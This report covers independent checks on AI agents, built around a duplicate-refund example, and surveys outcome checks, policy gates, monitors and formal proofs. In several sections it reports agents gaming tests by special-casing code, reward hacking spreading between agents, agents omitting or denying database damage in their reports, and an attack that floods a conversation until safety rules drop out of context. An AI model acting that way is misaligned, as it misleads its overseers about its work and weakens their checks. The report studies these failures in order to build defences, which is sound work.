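# Independent checks on AI agents: what each can confirm and where their gaps overlap

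## What has to be confirmed about an agent's action, and why one check is not enough

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by calling tools and reacting to the results. The tools are mostly ordinary software, such as a payment system, a file editor or an email account. An agent's mistakes can therefore go beyond a chatbot's wrong answer and put money in the wrong account, often when nobody is watching.

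Verifying an agent's action means confirming, from evidence other than the agent's own account, that the action was authorised, happened, had the right result and served its intended purpose. No single method can confirm all four, so developers, governments and researchers are building several kinds of check: tests, permission rules, signed logs, models that review other models, tools that read a model's reasoning, and human review. Whether a set of checks is adequate depends on what each one can confirm and how often they all fail on the same case.

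### The agent, its harness and its trace

A model on its own produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model a list of tools, runs the tool calls it produces, returns the results and determines when the work counts as finished. A tool call is a structured request that names an operation and its arguments, such as a refund function with a charge number and an amount.

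*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats the acting system as a combination of four parts: the model, the harness, the environment it acts on, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. The harness handles permissions, retries and logging, so two companies that use the same model can have agents with very different failure rates, and a good test result for one agent is weak evidence about the other.

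A trace records the agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and tool results during a run. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a flight booking to distinguish the trace from the outcome. The trace may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

A check is a procedure that accepts or rejects a claim about what an agent did. Software, a model or a person compares the evidence with a specification, the written statement of what the agent must or must not do. A check's miss rate is the share of bad actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of good actions it flags.

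### Testing, checking a run and proving

People use the word "verification" for three activities that answer different questions.

Testing before use samples an agent's behaviour on prepared tasks. Testers repeat each task because a model's output varies from run to run. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³). The result also depends on how the pass condition is written. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking test as written because it had found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better. Prepared tasks also differ from live use, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency, gives three reasons to keep measuring systems after deployment: to confirm that they work reliably in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs and drift, and to find unexpected consequences of putting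 them into new settings.

Checking one run establishes whether that particular action was in order. The result does not carry over to later actions, but it is what a company needs when, for example, a customer disputes a payment.

Proving a property of all runs means showing mathematically that a program behaves in a certain way on every possible input. This can be practical for a small, fixed program. For example, an engineer might prove that a payment gateway never forwards a refund above its limit. It is less practical for the agent as a whole. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) cites an argument from Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, so it is less of an obstacle for the gateway than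 for the model. Bhatia and Neuman go further with their own objection that much of what people would like to prove about an agent has no formal statement.

It is easy to mistake evidence for one claim as evidence for another. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) describes a harness called Praxa whose code passed all 1,027 of its unit tests. In a separate pilot on 12 terminal tasks, an agent with Praxa's reliability layer completed 17 of 36 trials, the same number as the agent without it, and used about 37% more input tokens and 51% more output tokens. The unit tests are good evidence that the code follows its rules, but they are no evidence that it helps an agent complete more tasks. Neither result can show whether anyone had permitted a particular action.

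### One refund, six claims

Suppose a customer has paid a $480 charge twice, and the company tells its AI customer-service agent to refund the duplicate and close the ticket. The agent looks up the payments, calls the refund tool, receives a confirmation, closes the ticket and reports that it has issued the refund. The action counts as verified only if six claims hold, and each can fail while the other five hold.

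| Claim | What must be true of the refund | How it can fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Right system | The intended model ran, with the intended instructions | The hosting provider substitutes a cheaper model, which happens to handle the refund correctly |
| Authority | The agent had permission to refund this charge, for this amount, at this time | Refunds above $250 need a supervisor's approval; nobody gave it, and the payment tool accepted the call anyway |
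| True record | The record matches what happened | A logging fault drops the agent's lookup of the payments, so a careful refund looks like a careless one |
| Right result | The customer has the $480 and the ticket is closed | The payment provider acknowledges the request and rejects it an hour later |
| No side effects | Nothing else changed | The agent also merges two customer records, as its permissions allow, and the merge erases a delivery address |
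| Right purpose | The agent was not pursuing something else | The agent is working to maximise closed tickets, and on this ticket a correct refund is the quickest way |

The substitute model matters even though the customer got the money, because the company's reasons for trusting its agent come from tests of a particular model with particular instructions, and they no longer apply when either changes. Confirming which system acted still leaves the other claims unconfirmed. Trusted execution environments are protected areas of a processor that can supply attestation, which is signed evidence of which program ran. *Proof of Execution* (2026) points out that a program that passes attestation can still take an unauthorised sequence of actions. Similarly, a cryptographic proof that a computer evaluated a function correctly does not show whether the action was permitted.

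An agent can have access to a tool without being authorised to use it for a particular action. The refund tool accepts a call from any software that holds the right credential, and an instruction like "handle my travel" (Zhu and Cai's example) sets no spending limit. Whatever the prompt contains, Creadore's harness refuses a call unless it meets seven conditions, including an authenticated identity, a delegated scope that covers the action, approval where the policy requires it, enough remaining budget and a permission that nobody has revoked. Authorisation is weak wherever it relies on the model's own word. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) has reviewers look for operations whose authorisation depends on the model being truthful about its intent, and rates this as one of two questions that most deployments cannot yet answer satisfactorily.

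A refund passes through several states between the tool call and the customer's bank account, and a careless log doesn't distinguish them. Creadore separates actions that the model has proposed, that the harness has admitted, that the harness has dispatched, and that a separate check of the outside world has confirmed. The provider's acknowledgement shows only that the action was dispatched. If the connection times out after the agent has sent the refund, the log should record it as "uncertain" until someone queries the provider by a route that does more than repeat the original response. An agent that assumes the refund succeeded may leave the customer unpaid, while one that assumes it failed and tries again may pay out $960, unless each refund carries an identifier that lets the provider recognise a repeat.

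Checking whether the result is what the company asked for involves both rules and intent. Software can compare the amount, the charge number and the ticket's status with the instruction and return a yes or a no. It cannot do that for what the customer really wanted, which may have been to cancel a second subscription. Bhatia and Neuman argue that a check can only estimate this kind of intent, even afterwards, because users' feedback measures what they will tolerate more than what they meant. They want systems to report a pass or fail on the rules and a separate score for intent, explicitly marked as uncertain. That seems right, though they acknowledge that nobody can calibrate the score properly because there is no ground truth to compare it with. A company probably gains more by writing down more of its intent. If a refund form has a box for cancellations, for example, software can check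 that part of the request.

Bhatia and Neuman also show how a check can work correctly and still lead to a bad result. In their example, an agent pays a holding deposit on a rental apartment, and the letting agency's agent then demands the customer's complete bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly stops the exchange, but the customer loses the deposit.

Confirming that "nothing else changed" is hard because "else" has no defined limit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists silent edits and deletions of files, leaks of private data and unauthorised financial transactions among the things that can go wrong when agents act faster than people can meaningfully review. A check can detect a problem only if it covers the place where the problem occurs. Anthropic's guide includes a sample test for a refund agent that requires an identity check, a refund of no more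 than $100, a confirmation message, a processed refund and a resolved ticket. The $480 refund would fail that test because of its amount, even if it was deserved. The merged customer record would go undetected because the test does not cover changes to customer records.

Purpose differs from the other things to confirm because a run can fail on purpose alone and be correct in every other respect. An agent whose goal is to close tickets refunds the $480 today because a refund closes the ticket, but next week it may close a ticket without paying if that is quicker. The ledger for this one refund would look the same if the agent were doing its job, so the evidence has to come from the agent's reasoning, its internal workings or its conduct over many cases.

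Zhu and Cai describe a similar chain, from the interpretation of the request through authority and permission to execution, final state and side effects. They add a link for containment or recovery when something fails. They call an agent's success verifiable only if the evidence comes from outside the model's account of what it did. They warn that when the acting model is the only judge, its judgement tends to repeat the errors it made in acting.

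### Defence in depth and the multiplication behind it

No check covers all six claims, and every check misses some failures even on the claims it covers. The standard answer in safety engineering is defence in depth, which puts several protections between a hazard and the harm so that the system stays safe even if some of them fail.

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the work, and their effect is usually brief. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures,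 and can lie dormant for years. In the refund case, a reviewer who approves a payment without reading it commits an active failure. An unwritten refund policy is a latent condition. It is worse for the company because it can weaken the permission rule, the automated reviewer and the human reviewer at the same time.

The appeal of stacking checks rests on multiplication. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of bad refunds, and the company blocks a refund if either check flags it. Out of 1,000 bad refunds, one check lets 100 through. If the other misses 10% of those 100, only ten get past both, and the joint miss rate, the share of bad actions that all the checks let through, is 1%. In general:

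P(both miss) = P(check A misses) × P(check B misses, given that A has missed)

Check B's ordinary miss rate can replace the last term only if the two checks' errors are independent, meaning that B does no worse on the refunds A missed than on any others. If both checks consult the same faulty customer record, B may miss all 100, and the joint miss rate stays at 10%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares the two extremes. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, far less often than a single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten. The paper is about techniques for making AI models safe, but the same arithmetic applies to checks on an agent. A company has to measure where its own checks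 fall between these extremes.

This assumption can fail in medicine. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US agency for healthcare quality, describes three safeguards against operating on the wrong side of a patient: conventions for labelling the X-ray, a protocol for the surgeon and patient to mark the site together, and a second look at the record and the mark in the operating room. In an emergency, all three can fail at once. The technician hurries and mislabels the X-ray, the patient is unconscious and cannot help mark the site, and the surgeon first meets the patient on the operating table.

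A second, more easily overlooked condition is that both checks must be able to catch the same failure. Suppose a company uses a permission check and a comparison of the ledger before and after the refund, and each misses 10% of the failures it is designed to catch. If the agent refunds the correct $480 without the supervisor's approval, the ledger comparison finds nothing wrong. Its miss rate on that kind of failure is 100%, so the joint miss rate is 10% × 100%, or 10%, the same as for the permission check alone. A company with six checks, one for each claim, therefore has only one layer of protection for each claim.

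*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) notes that Reason's picture draws attention to randomness, as opposed to deliberate action. This is a greater limitation for AI agents than for hospitals. A fraudster who hides instructions in a customer's message can keep trying until one gets past every check, and an agent with a purpose of its own might do the same. A miss rate measured on ordinary mistakes therefore probably understates how often an adversary would get through. Perneger also surveyed 85 people, mostly from healthcare quality and safety, who considered themselves familiar with the model. Asked how to make the system in the picture safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice. The sample was self-selected, but the result is a reason to consider fixing the existing checks after a failure before adding another.

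### Why several approaches are under construction at once

Checks vary partly because there are six claims to confirm. A signed log, for example, confirms a different claim from a test of the final balance. Work on some claims is further along than on others. *Right to History* (2026) reports that the field has built rules for what an agent may do (the policy layer) but not a tamper-evident record that outsiders can verify (the evidence layer). *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) audited 63 publicly available artifacts and found that controls on tool use and traces were far easier to inspect than the independence of the validators or the means of recovery. The audit may have missed controls that companies have not made public.

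Checks also differ in the evidence they read. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a report on this subject. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, non-profit groups and universities, along with a literature review and their own analysis. The institute's summary, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, names four places to look:

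- External actions are what the agent does to the world: the refund call, the ledger entry, the closed ticket.
- The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. It might show that the agent chose the refund because a refund closes the ticket.
- Internal activations are the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. A probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers, can look for signs of deception that never appear in the text.
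- Messages between agents matter when the refund agent consults, say, a billing agent and a fraud agent before it pays.

Some of these places are more informative than others. A monitor, meaning a model or program that reads a trace and flags suspect actions, can work from actions alone. The report's executive summary treats this as a minimum that works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating, such as a refund to a stranger's account, but it can miss a correct refund made for the wrong reason. The same summary rates the chain of thought as the most informative signal at present. *Monitoring Monitorability*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, supports that rating with experiments in which monitors that read the reasoning text outperformed those that saw only actions. The paper also found that frontier models are "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable", which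 is a reason to keep reading the ledger as well. Developers have begun to use simple probes in some products, but more ambitious methods for examining a model's internals remain experimental.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), published by the Australian government, notes that when several agents work together, their planning and deliberation are spread across many contexts and handoffs, so no single log holds the full chain of reasoning. A reviewer with only the refund agent's trace would see that the fraud agent had approved the payment, but not why.

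The kind of check needed also depends on who needs convincing. The company that built the agent wants to find and fix faults, and can read everything. The customer wants to know that the $480 has arrived, but has no access to the company's logs and little reason to trust them. A regulator wants evidence about thousands of refunds, in a form the company could not have edited afterwards. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that users, operators, auditors and affected third parties may need different views of an action, provided those views stay connected to the same action. A check that fully satisfies the developer can be useless to the customer and the regulator, which is why signed records and outside audits are being developed alongside internal monitoring, even where they cover the same claim.

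Finally, checks may stop working at different times. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did. OpenAI denied that this was intentional, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the thoughts of AI models would keep getting harder to monitor. A company that relied on reading its agent's reasoning would see less of it after such an upgrade, but could still compare the ledger before and after each refund. Other changes could weaken checks on results instead, for example if agents take on tasks whose results people can no longer judge.

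Taylor and colleagues count more than twenty ways in which current oversight could weaken, and they advise developers to use a diverse set of available techniques to protect against gaps in any one place. They think existing techniques could probably have prevented some past failures if developers had used them. They also advise keeping the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that these remain unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the sources developers do train against. For the refund agent, that would mean never rewarding or penalising the model for what it writes in its chain of thought, so that the text remains useful as evidence. In a post introducing the report, Taylor lists an open research question: which monitoring approaches share failures or are likely to degrade together. Dung and Mai would also keep methods in reserve beyond those in daily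 use. If AI systems began to resist shutdown, for instance, developers would want to have a training method ready that makes such resistance less likely.

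## Checking the result: tests, recomputation and before-and-after comparison

An outcome check inspects the state the agent left behind instead of relying on the agent's own report. Most outcome checks use one or more of four methods. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected value. Recomputation recalculates a figure from the source records. A before-and-after comparison lists the differences between two snapshots of a database. Content inspection means reading what the agent delivered, such as a letter or a spreadsheet.

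The agent's own report is a poor substitute for checking the result, even when the agent has no reason to mislead anyone. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small open-weight models database tasks that contained hazards and used a program to score the damage. At least a fifth of the damaging runs ended without a usable report from the agent, usually because it ran out of turns. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, agents missed or denied the change. Larger models may well report better, but some errors never show up in a report. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, describes a run in which everything the user could see looked correct and only the data type of one stored field was wrong. A refund amount could similarly be saved as text instead of a number, so that later totals leave it out.

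### The refund, written as conditions

Suppose the customer's two $480 payments have the charge numbers 101 and 102, and 102 is the duplicate. The company takes a snapshot of its database before the agent starts and another after it finishes. The refund passes if all of these conditions hold:

| Evidence | Condition | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Refund table | One new row, for charge 102, with the amount 480.00 stored as a number | Before-and-after comparison |
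| Payment provider | A fresh query returns "settled" for that refund | Content inspection |
| Customer's payments | Charges minus refunds come to $480, down from $960 | Recomputation |
| Ticket | The status has gone from "open" to "closed" | Before-and-after comparison |
| Confirmation email | The text gives the right amount and order | Content inspection |
| Everything else in the database | No row is new, missing or different, apart from listed fields such as "last updated" | Before-and-after comparison |

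*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses similar conditions for retail refunds in a benchmark of 507 business tasks. Many failed attempts ended without an error after valid actions, so a log of tool errors would not have revealed them. The best of the 18 models, Claude Opus 5, succeeded on 66.50% of single attempts, but it succeeded on all 20 attempts for only 47.53% of the tasks. A company therefore has to run the check on every live refund, including kinds the agent has handled correctly before.

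The last row of the table covers mistakes that nobody thought to list. Any change that is neither expected nor on the list of ignored fields fails the task, which *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) calls a closed-world rule. The merged customer record in the earlier example would therefore fail the task, although no condition mentions merging.

The rule is harder to apply to a company's live database, where staff and customers change rows while the agent works. Agent-Diff avoids this problem by giving each run its own copy of the database, so every difference comes from the agent. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that separates the agent's changes from everyone else's. Before the agent acts, the application records the changes it approves. The agent's command then runs inside a private transaction, a group of changes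 that the database can still undo, and EffectMatch compares the changes it observes there with the approved list. The database commits the changes if the two match exactly and undoes them if they differ. If EffectMatch cannot establish that it has observed every change, it classes the outcome as indeterminate, and the workflow does not treat it as a success.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an application approves changing an invoice from "pending" to "paid". A trigger, which is a rule that the database runs automatically when a row changes, also inserts a notification that nobody approved. Reading the invoice again would confirm that it is paid but miss the notification. On 12 business tasks, EffectMatch let every clean run through and rejected all 39 combinations of task and deliberate fault. The researchers chose those faults, so the result is weak evidence of how EffectMatch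 handles faults they did not anticipate. EffectMatch cannot undo a payment already sent to an outside provider and can only stop the later steps. Zhang and colleagues also say that the agent must not supply either the list of approved changes or the list of observed ones.

A wrong refund can still meet every condition in the table. Suppose the customer has already complained to their bank, which has reversed the duplicate charge. The provider keeps disputes in a separate system that the snapshots do not cover, and the reversal has not yet reached the company's ledger. The agent refunds charge 102. All six conditions hold, but the customer has now received $960 back and paid nothing for the order. The company can add a condition that no dispute is open on the charge, but only once someone has thought of it. Every snapshot leaves some things out. Pysklo and colleagues exclude notifications,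 analytics and caching from theirs as irrelevant to the score, which is reasonable in a benchmark, but in a live company an unwanted notification reaches a real person.

Of the six claims, outcome checks can confirm "right result", to the extent that the company has written down what the result should be, and "no side effects", within what the snapshots cover. They help with "true record" by exposing a reported refund that is missing from the ledger, but they cannot reconstruct the steps in between. They cannot confirm "right system" or "right purpose", and they provide only limited evidence of "authority". A condition can require a supervisor's approval in the database, but it cannot show that the supervisor entered it, and the check runs only after the money has been paid.

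### How one system divides the work

*INTERLOCK* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each method is used. The Interlock system generates office tasks for training agents, each with a folder of files and a private list of criteria for judging the finished work. Of the 99,219 criteria across 3,278 tasks, 44% rely on content inspection, 41% on recomputation, 11% on comparing the initial and final states and 4% on matching text. Recomputation's share rises to 58% in tasks that involve transforming or migrating data, and content inspection's rises to 54% in tasks that involve designing or constructing something.

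AI agents wrote these criteria for synthetic tasks, so the shares describe one system's design and may not resemble what companies do. They still suggest how much of the checking ordinary software could do. A program can recompute a total, compare two states or match text, and it will return the same answer each time. Content inspection often requires judgement, for example about whether a note explains a decision. In Interlock, a second model applies all the criteria, opening files and writing scripts as needed. Only about one criterion in nine uses state comparison, the method best suited to finding side effects.

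Judges seem to check work better when they can run scripts. Hao and colleagues had two judges select training examples from the same pool of attempts, using the same underlying model and the same criteria. One judge could run scripts on the files, while the other could only read a text version. A model trained on the first judge's selection passed 18.33% of the tasks in AutomationBench, an outside benchmark. When trained on the second judge's selection, it passed 13.17%, less than the 14.33% it passed before this training. The judge that ran scripts wrote only about 11% more text. The evidence is indirect because these results measure the value of the selected examples, not how often each judge was wrong.

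Even the better judge missed errors. In one payroll task, an attempt passed all 29 criteria although the agent had used a tax rate of 19.5% instead of the 22% required by the written rule. An employee with $96 of gross pay would have received $77.28 instead of $74.88. The researchers found the mistake in a separate audit of the files, but a single recomputation from the written rule would also have caught it.

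### Pairing each check with a level of the specification

A long list of conditions can show that a task failed without showing where it went wrong. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, propose a structure for this, borrowed from the V-model in software engineering, which pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing. They reserve the word "verification" for checks that meet four conditions:

- **Externality:** the verdict comes from a component other than the one that produced the work.
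- **Authority:** the controlling software enforces the verdict, and the agent cannot treat it as advice.
- **Pairing:** each check examines work at exactly one level of the specification, so a rejection identifies the level where the fault arose.
- **Bounded termination:** each level allows a fixed number of rejections, after which the system declines to answer and names the level that failed.

A coding agent that runs the tests but can submit its work whatever they show fails the authority condition. Applied to the refund, the three levels and their checks would look like this:

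| Level of the specification | In the refund | Paired check |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Return the duplicate $480 and close the ticket | Acceptance: the conditions on the ledger and ticket hold |
| Decomposition into subtasks | Find the payments, identify the duplicate, refund it, close the ticket | Integration: the refunded charge is the one that the lookup identified |
| Single step | Call the refund tool for charge 102 and $480 | Unit: the tool returned a refund record without an error |

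Afoud and Wu tested part of this design in a pilot. They gave a Llama model with 8 billion parameters two tools for searching a set of paragraphs and five questions that each required four linked facts. Over 47 runs, they compared a plain agent, an agent with a planner, a verified agent, a verified agent with a planner, and a verified agent with a planner and model judges. The two unverified agents answered none of the questions in ten runs each. The verified agent without a planner answered eight of ten correctly and declined the other two. Rule-based checks, which need no model, produced eight of the nine corrections. With a planner, the verified agent answered only one in ten.

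The eight-to-zero result is weaker evidence than it looks. The verified agent's second pass reproduced its first exactly, so its ten runs count as only five, one per question. The verified agents also had three loop controls that the others lacked, including one that blocks a repeated tool call. Afoud and Wu concede that this block alone could plausibly explain why the agents stopped getting stuck. The pilot is decent evidence that a small amount of outside software can make a weak agent stop for a stated reason. But no configuration gave a confident wrong answer, so the pilot could not show whether the checks catch wrong work or how often they miss it.

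One failed run does support pairing. The agent's plan had four subtasks, and the third referred to "the region" found in the second, but the second had returned a person. Each completed subtask passed its unit check because its answer was of the expected type and appeared in a retrieved paragraph. The pilot had no integration check, which would have found the mismatch without calling a model. A refund agent could fail in the same way by correctly identifying charge 102 as the duplicate and then issuing a valid refund for charge 101. The acceptance check would reject the final state, while an integration check could stop the agent before it closed the ticket.

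### How often wrong work passes the tests

Coding offers the best measurements, because public benchmarks keep thousands of accepted patches (changes to a program's code) that researchers can retest. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. All the patches had passed the benchmark's own tests, but the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

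That figure is the share of accepted patches that were wrong. The miss rate, the share of wrong patches that the tests accepted, is higher. Thirty agents attempting 500 tasks each produced 15,000 patches, so 3,959 must have failed the original tests. If all of those were wrong, there were 6,143 wrong patches in total, and the original tests accepted about 36% of them.

Even a very small gap in a test can let wrong patches pass. One issue required a change to how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so the password has to be converted first. The original test used only a password that was already text, and 25 patches without the conversion passed it. To find such gaps, Yu and colleagues had a model write tests for code that the original tests never ran. The model then wrote wrong patches that still passed, and more tests to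 reject them.

Stronger tests can also reject good work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, notes that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the reference solution. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flags tests stricter than the written task in 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. When the researchers relaxed the tests on flagged tasks, 61% of the patches that had failed only the evaluation tests passed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken in some way. Its human reviewers found tests weak enough to pass incomplete fixes in 9.4% of tasks, while a review led by AI agents found them in 4.1%. Anyone who tightens a test should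 therefore try it on correct work as well as wrong work, because the test may catch more errors but also reject more good work.

Some requirements never get into a test. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research group METR had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers accepting only 68% of the human patches that their projects had merged. Some rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, which better tests could catch. Others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The agents could not respond to feedback, and the newest model dated from September 2025, so the share rejected may be lower today.

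Sometimes even people cannot tell whether a result is right. In a study that Wu and colleagues discuss, researchers compared the behaviour of 877 accepted patches with that of the reference solutions and found suspicious differences in 260. They examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect, four correct and 51 uncertain. A check that returns only "pass" or "fail" cannot record that uncertainty, so a company would do better to add a third verdict for such cases and send them to a person.

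Tests that an agent writes for itself are weaker still. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluated agents' tests on 82,579 candidate patches across 619 tasks. In the best configuration, the tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference fix in 59.29% of tasks. In only 9.21% of tasks did they also classify every other sampled patch correctly. That standard is strict, and it relies on the benchmarks' own imperfect tests to determine which patches are correct. Reusing a test as feedback seems to weaken it further. Wu and colleagues report a study in which 21.8% of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed generated tests failed the withheld ones. After the model revised its patches using the generated tests, the share was 25.5%. More patches passed after revision, so the two groups differ, but the result supports keeping some tests hidden until the work is finished.

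### Tests the agent can edit or satisfy without doing the task

Wrong work can pass a weak test by accident. An agent can also make a test pass deliberately, by changing the test or writing code that satisfies only that test. Wu and colleagues describe an early program-repair experiment on the interpreter for the programming language PHP, in which the patched interpreter was used to help determine whether its own tests passed.

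In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) measured how often current models do this by giving three Claude models coding tasks whose visible tests contradicted the written task or each other, so that only a cheat could pass. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). The agents had permission to edit the tests, but in all 55 cheats that Ghosh analysed, they left the tests alone and added a special case to their own code that returned the answer the faulty test expected, so making the test file read-only would not have prevented any of these cheats.

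Hidden tests are a better defence. Ghosh runs them on a copy of the work that he takes after the agent's container has stopped, so the agent can neither read the tests nor change the copy. Adding one sentence that told Sonnet not to special-case tests also helped, cutting its cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to one with no loss on the honest versions. The agent's report can also be useful as a lead. Sonnet and Opus did not volunteer their special cases in any of 52 cheats, but they admitted every cheat when Ghosh asked for a final report. Asking takes little effort, though these admissions do not guarantee an honest answer from a deceptive agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that this kind of cheating spreads between agents, which is a further concern for a company that runs many of them.

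An edited test file is, on its own, weak evidence of tampering. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four coding agents and found edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, which is expected when the task asks for new tests. The agent's version of the tests never passed when the original tests failed. Rerunning the original tests is a better check than flagging every edit.

Even hidden tests cannot show whether the agent copied a correct patch. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) found that agents had retrieved an existing solution in 4.32% of runs, and that 72.34% of those runs passed. The copied code may be good, but the pass is misleading if the company wanted to know whether the agent could solve the problem itself.

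The checking software can also be faulty. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark grader that reset the database, replayed the reference solution to work out the right answer, and then failed to restore the agent's version. Scoring a failed run again made the database check pass, because the grader was then comparing the reference solution with itself. Scoring the same run twice and comparing the results can expose this kind of fault, as can confirming that the database still holds what the agent left there. Both tests are easy to run and need neither a model nor a person.

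## Enforcing rules before an action runs, and proving properties of code

An outcome check can find a wrong refund only after the agent has sent it. A policy gate, which is a program between the agent and its tools, compares each proposed call with written rules before the call runs. Because a gate is ordinary code and often short, it is practical to prove properties of it formally.

### How a gate decides

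When the model proposes a tool call, the harness passes it to the gate instead of running it. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness of this kind, writes the gate's decision as a function:

D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, prompt or deny

"Prompt" means putting the call to a person. The state covers what has happened so far, so a verdict can depend on earlier calls.

A company could put the same rules in the agent's instructions, but the model may lose or disregard them. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker keeps up a harmless conversation until the safety rules drop out of the limited text a model can take in, then makes the harmful request. A gate keeps its rules outside that text, so a long conversation cannot displace them.

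A policy for the refund agent might look like this, with a limit of $2,000 a day across all customers:

```
when the agent proposes refund(charge, amount):
    if the charge is not on this customer's account:         BLOCK
    if amount <= 0 or amount > what is left on the charge:   BLOCK
    if refunded_today + amount > 2000:                       BLOCK
    if amount > 250 and no supervisor has approved it:       ASK A SUPERVISOR
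    otherwise:                                               ALLOW, and add amount

to refunded_today

when the agent proposes find_payments or close_ticket
for this customer:                                           ALLOW

when the agent proposes anything else:                       BLOCK
```

Suppose the agent has already refunded $1,300 today when it proposes the $480 refund for charge 102. An hour later, it proposes refunding another customer $240 of charge 315, which was for $300.

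| Rule | $480 for charge 102 | $240 for charge 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge is on the customer's account | Yes | Yes |
| Amount is within what is left on the charge | 480 of 480 | 240 of 300 |
| Day's total stays within $2,000 | 1,300 + 480 = 1,780 | 1,780 + 240 = 2,020, over the limit |
| Supervisor approves amounts above $250 | The gate holds the call until the supervisor approves | Not reached |
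| Verdict | Allow | Block |

The $240 refund would have been allowed in the morning, and a gate that checked each call separately would still allow it. To keep the total accurate, the gate has to count a refund whose connection timed out until someone establishes that it failed. It also has to handle calls one at a time, because two calls checked against the same old total could each fit under the limit and together exceed it. After the supervisor approves a call, the gate should apply every rule again, since other refunds may have used up the limit in the meantime.

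The last line of the policy follows Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth*, which recommends permitting nothing by default and enabling each action explicitly. Microsoft also advises developers to define the triggers for human review in code. If the model decides when to involve a supervisor, a hostile message or an ambiguous instruction can lead it to skip the review.

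### Research systems and what they cost in completed tasks

Researchers have built several rule languages for gates. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule might apply to financial transactions (the trigger) above a set amount (the condition) and require the user's confirmation (the response).

*Sapien* (2026) handles history more generally. Its policies describe whole sequences of permitted calls, and the gate allows a call only if the history plus that call begins one of those sequences. A policy can also carry a value from one step to the next. For example, if a lookup tool returned 102 as the duplicate charge, the policy could require the refund call to use 102, so the agent couldn't refund charge 101 by mistake.

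*NOMOS* (2026) turns the sentences of a company's written policy into rules. Each rule either forbids a tool call or sets a precondition for it, and includes the original sentence so that a person can compare the two. One rule, for example, applies to flight changes for passengers with basic economy tickets. Before the gate uses a rule, NOMOS checks that the tool exists, that it takes the argument the condition needs, and that the rule doesn't contradict another. A rule that mistranslates the original sentence can still pass these checks.

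A gate also needs facts that the agent cannot invent. NOMOS takes them only from the results of real tool calls and from the user's messages. A user's message is good evidence that the user agreed to something, but poor evidence that a supervisor did. *VeriGuard* (2025) verifies its policy code but uses a language model to extract the facts that the code needs at run time. This is more flexible with untidy data, but a verified policy can still return the wrong verdict if the model extracts a wrong value.

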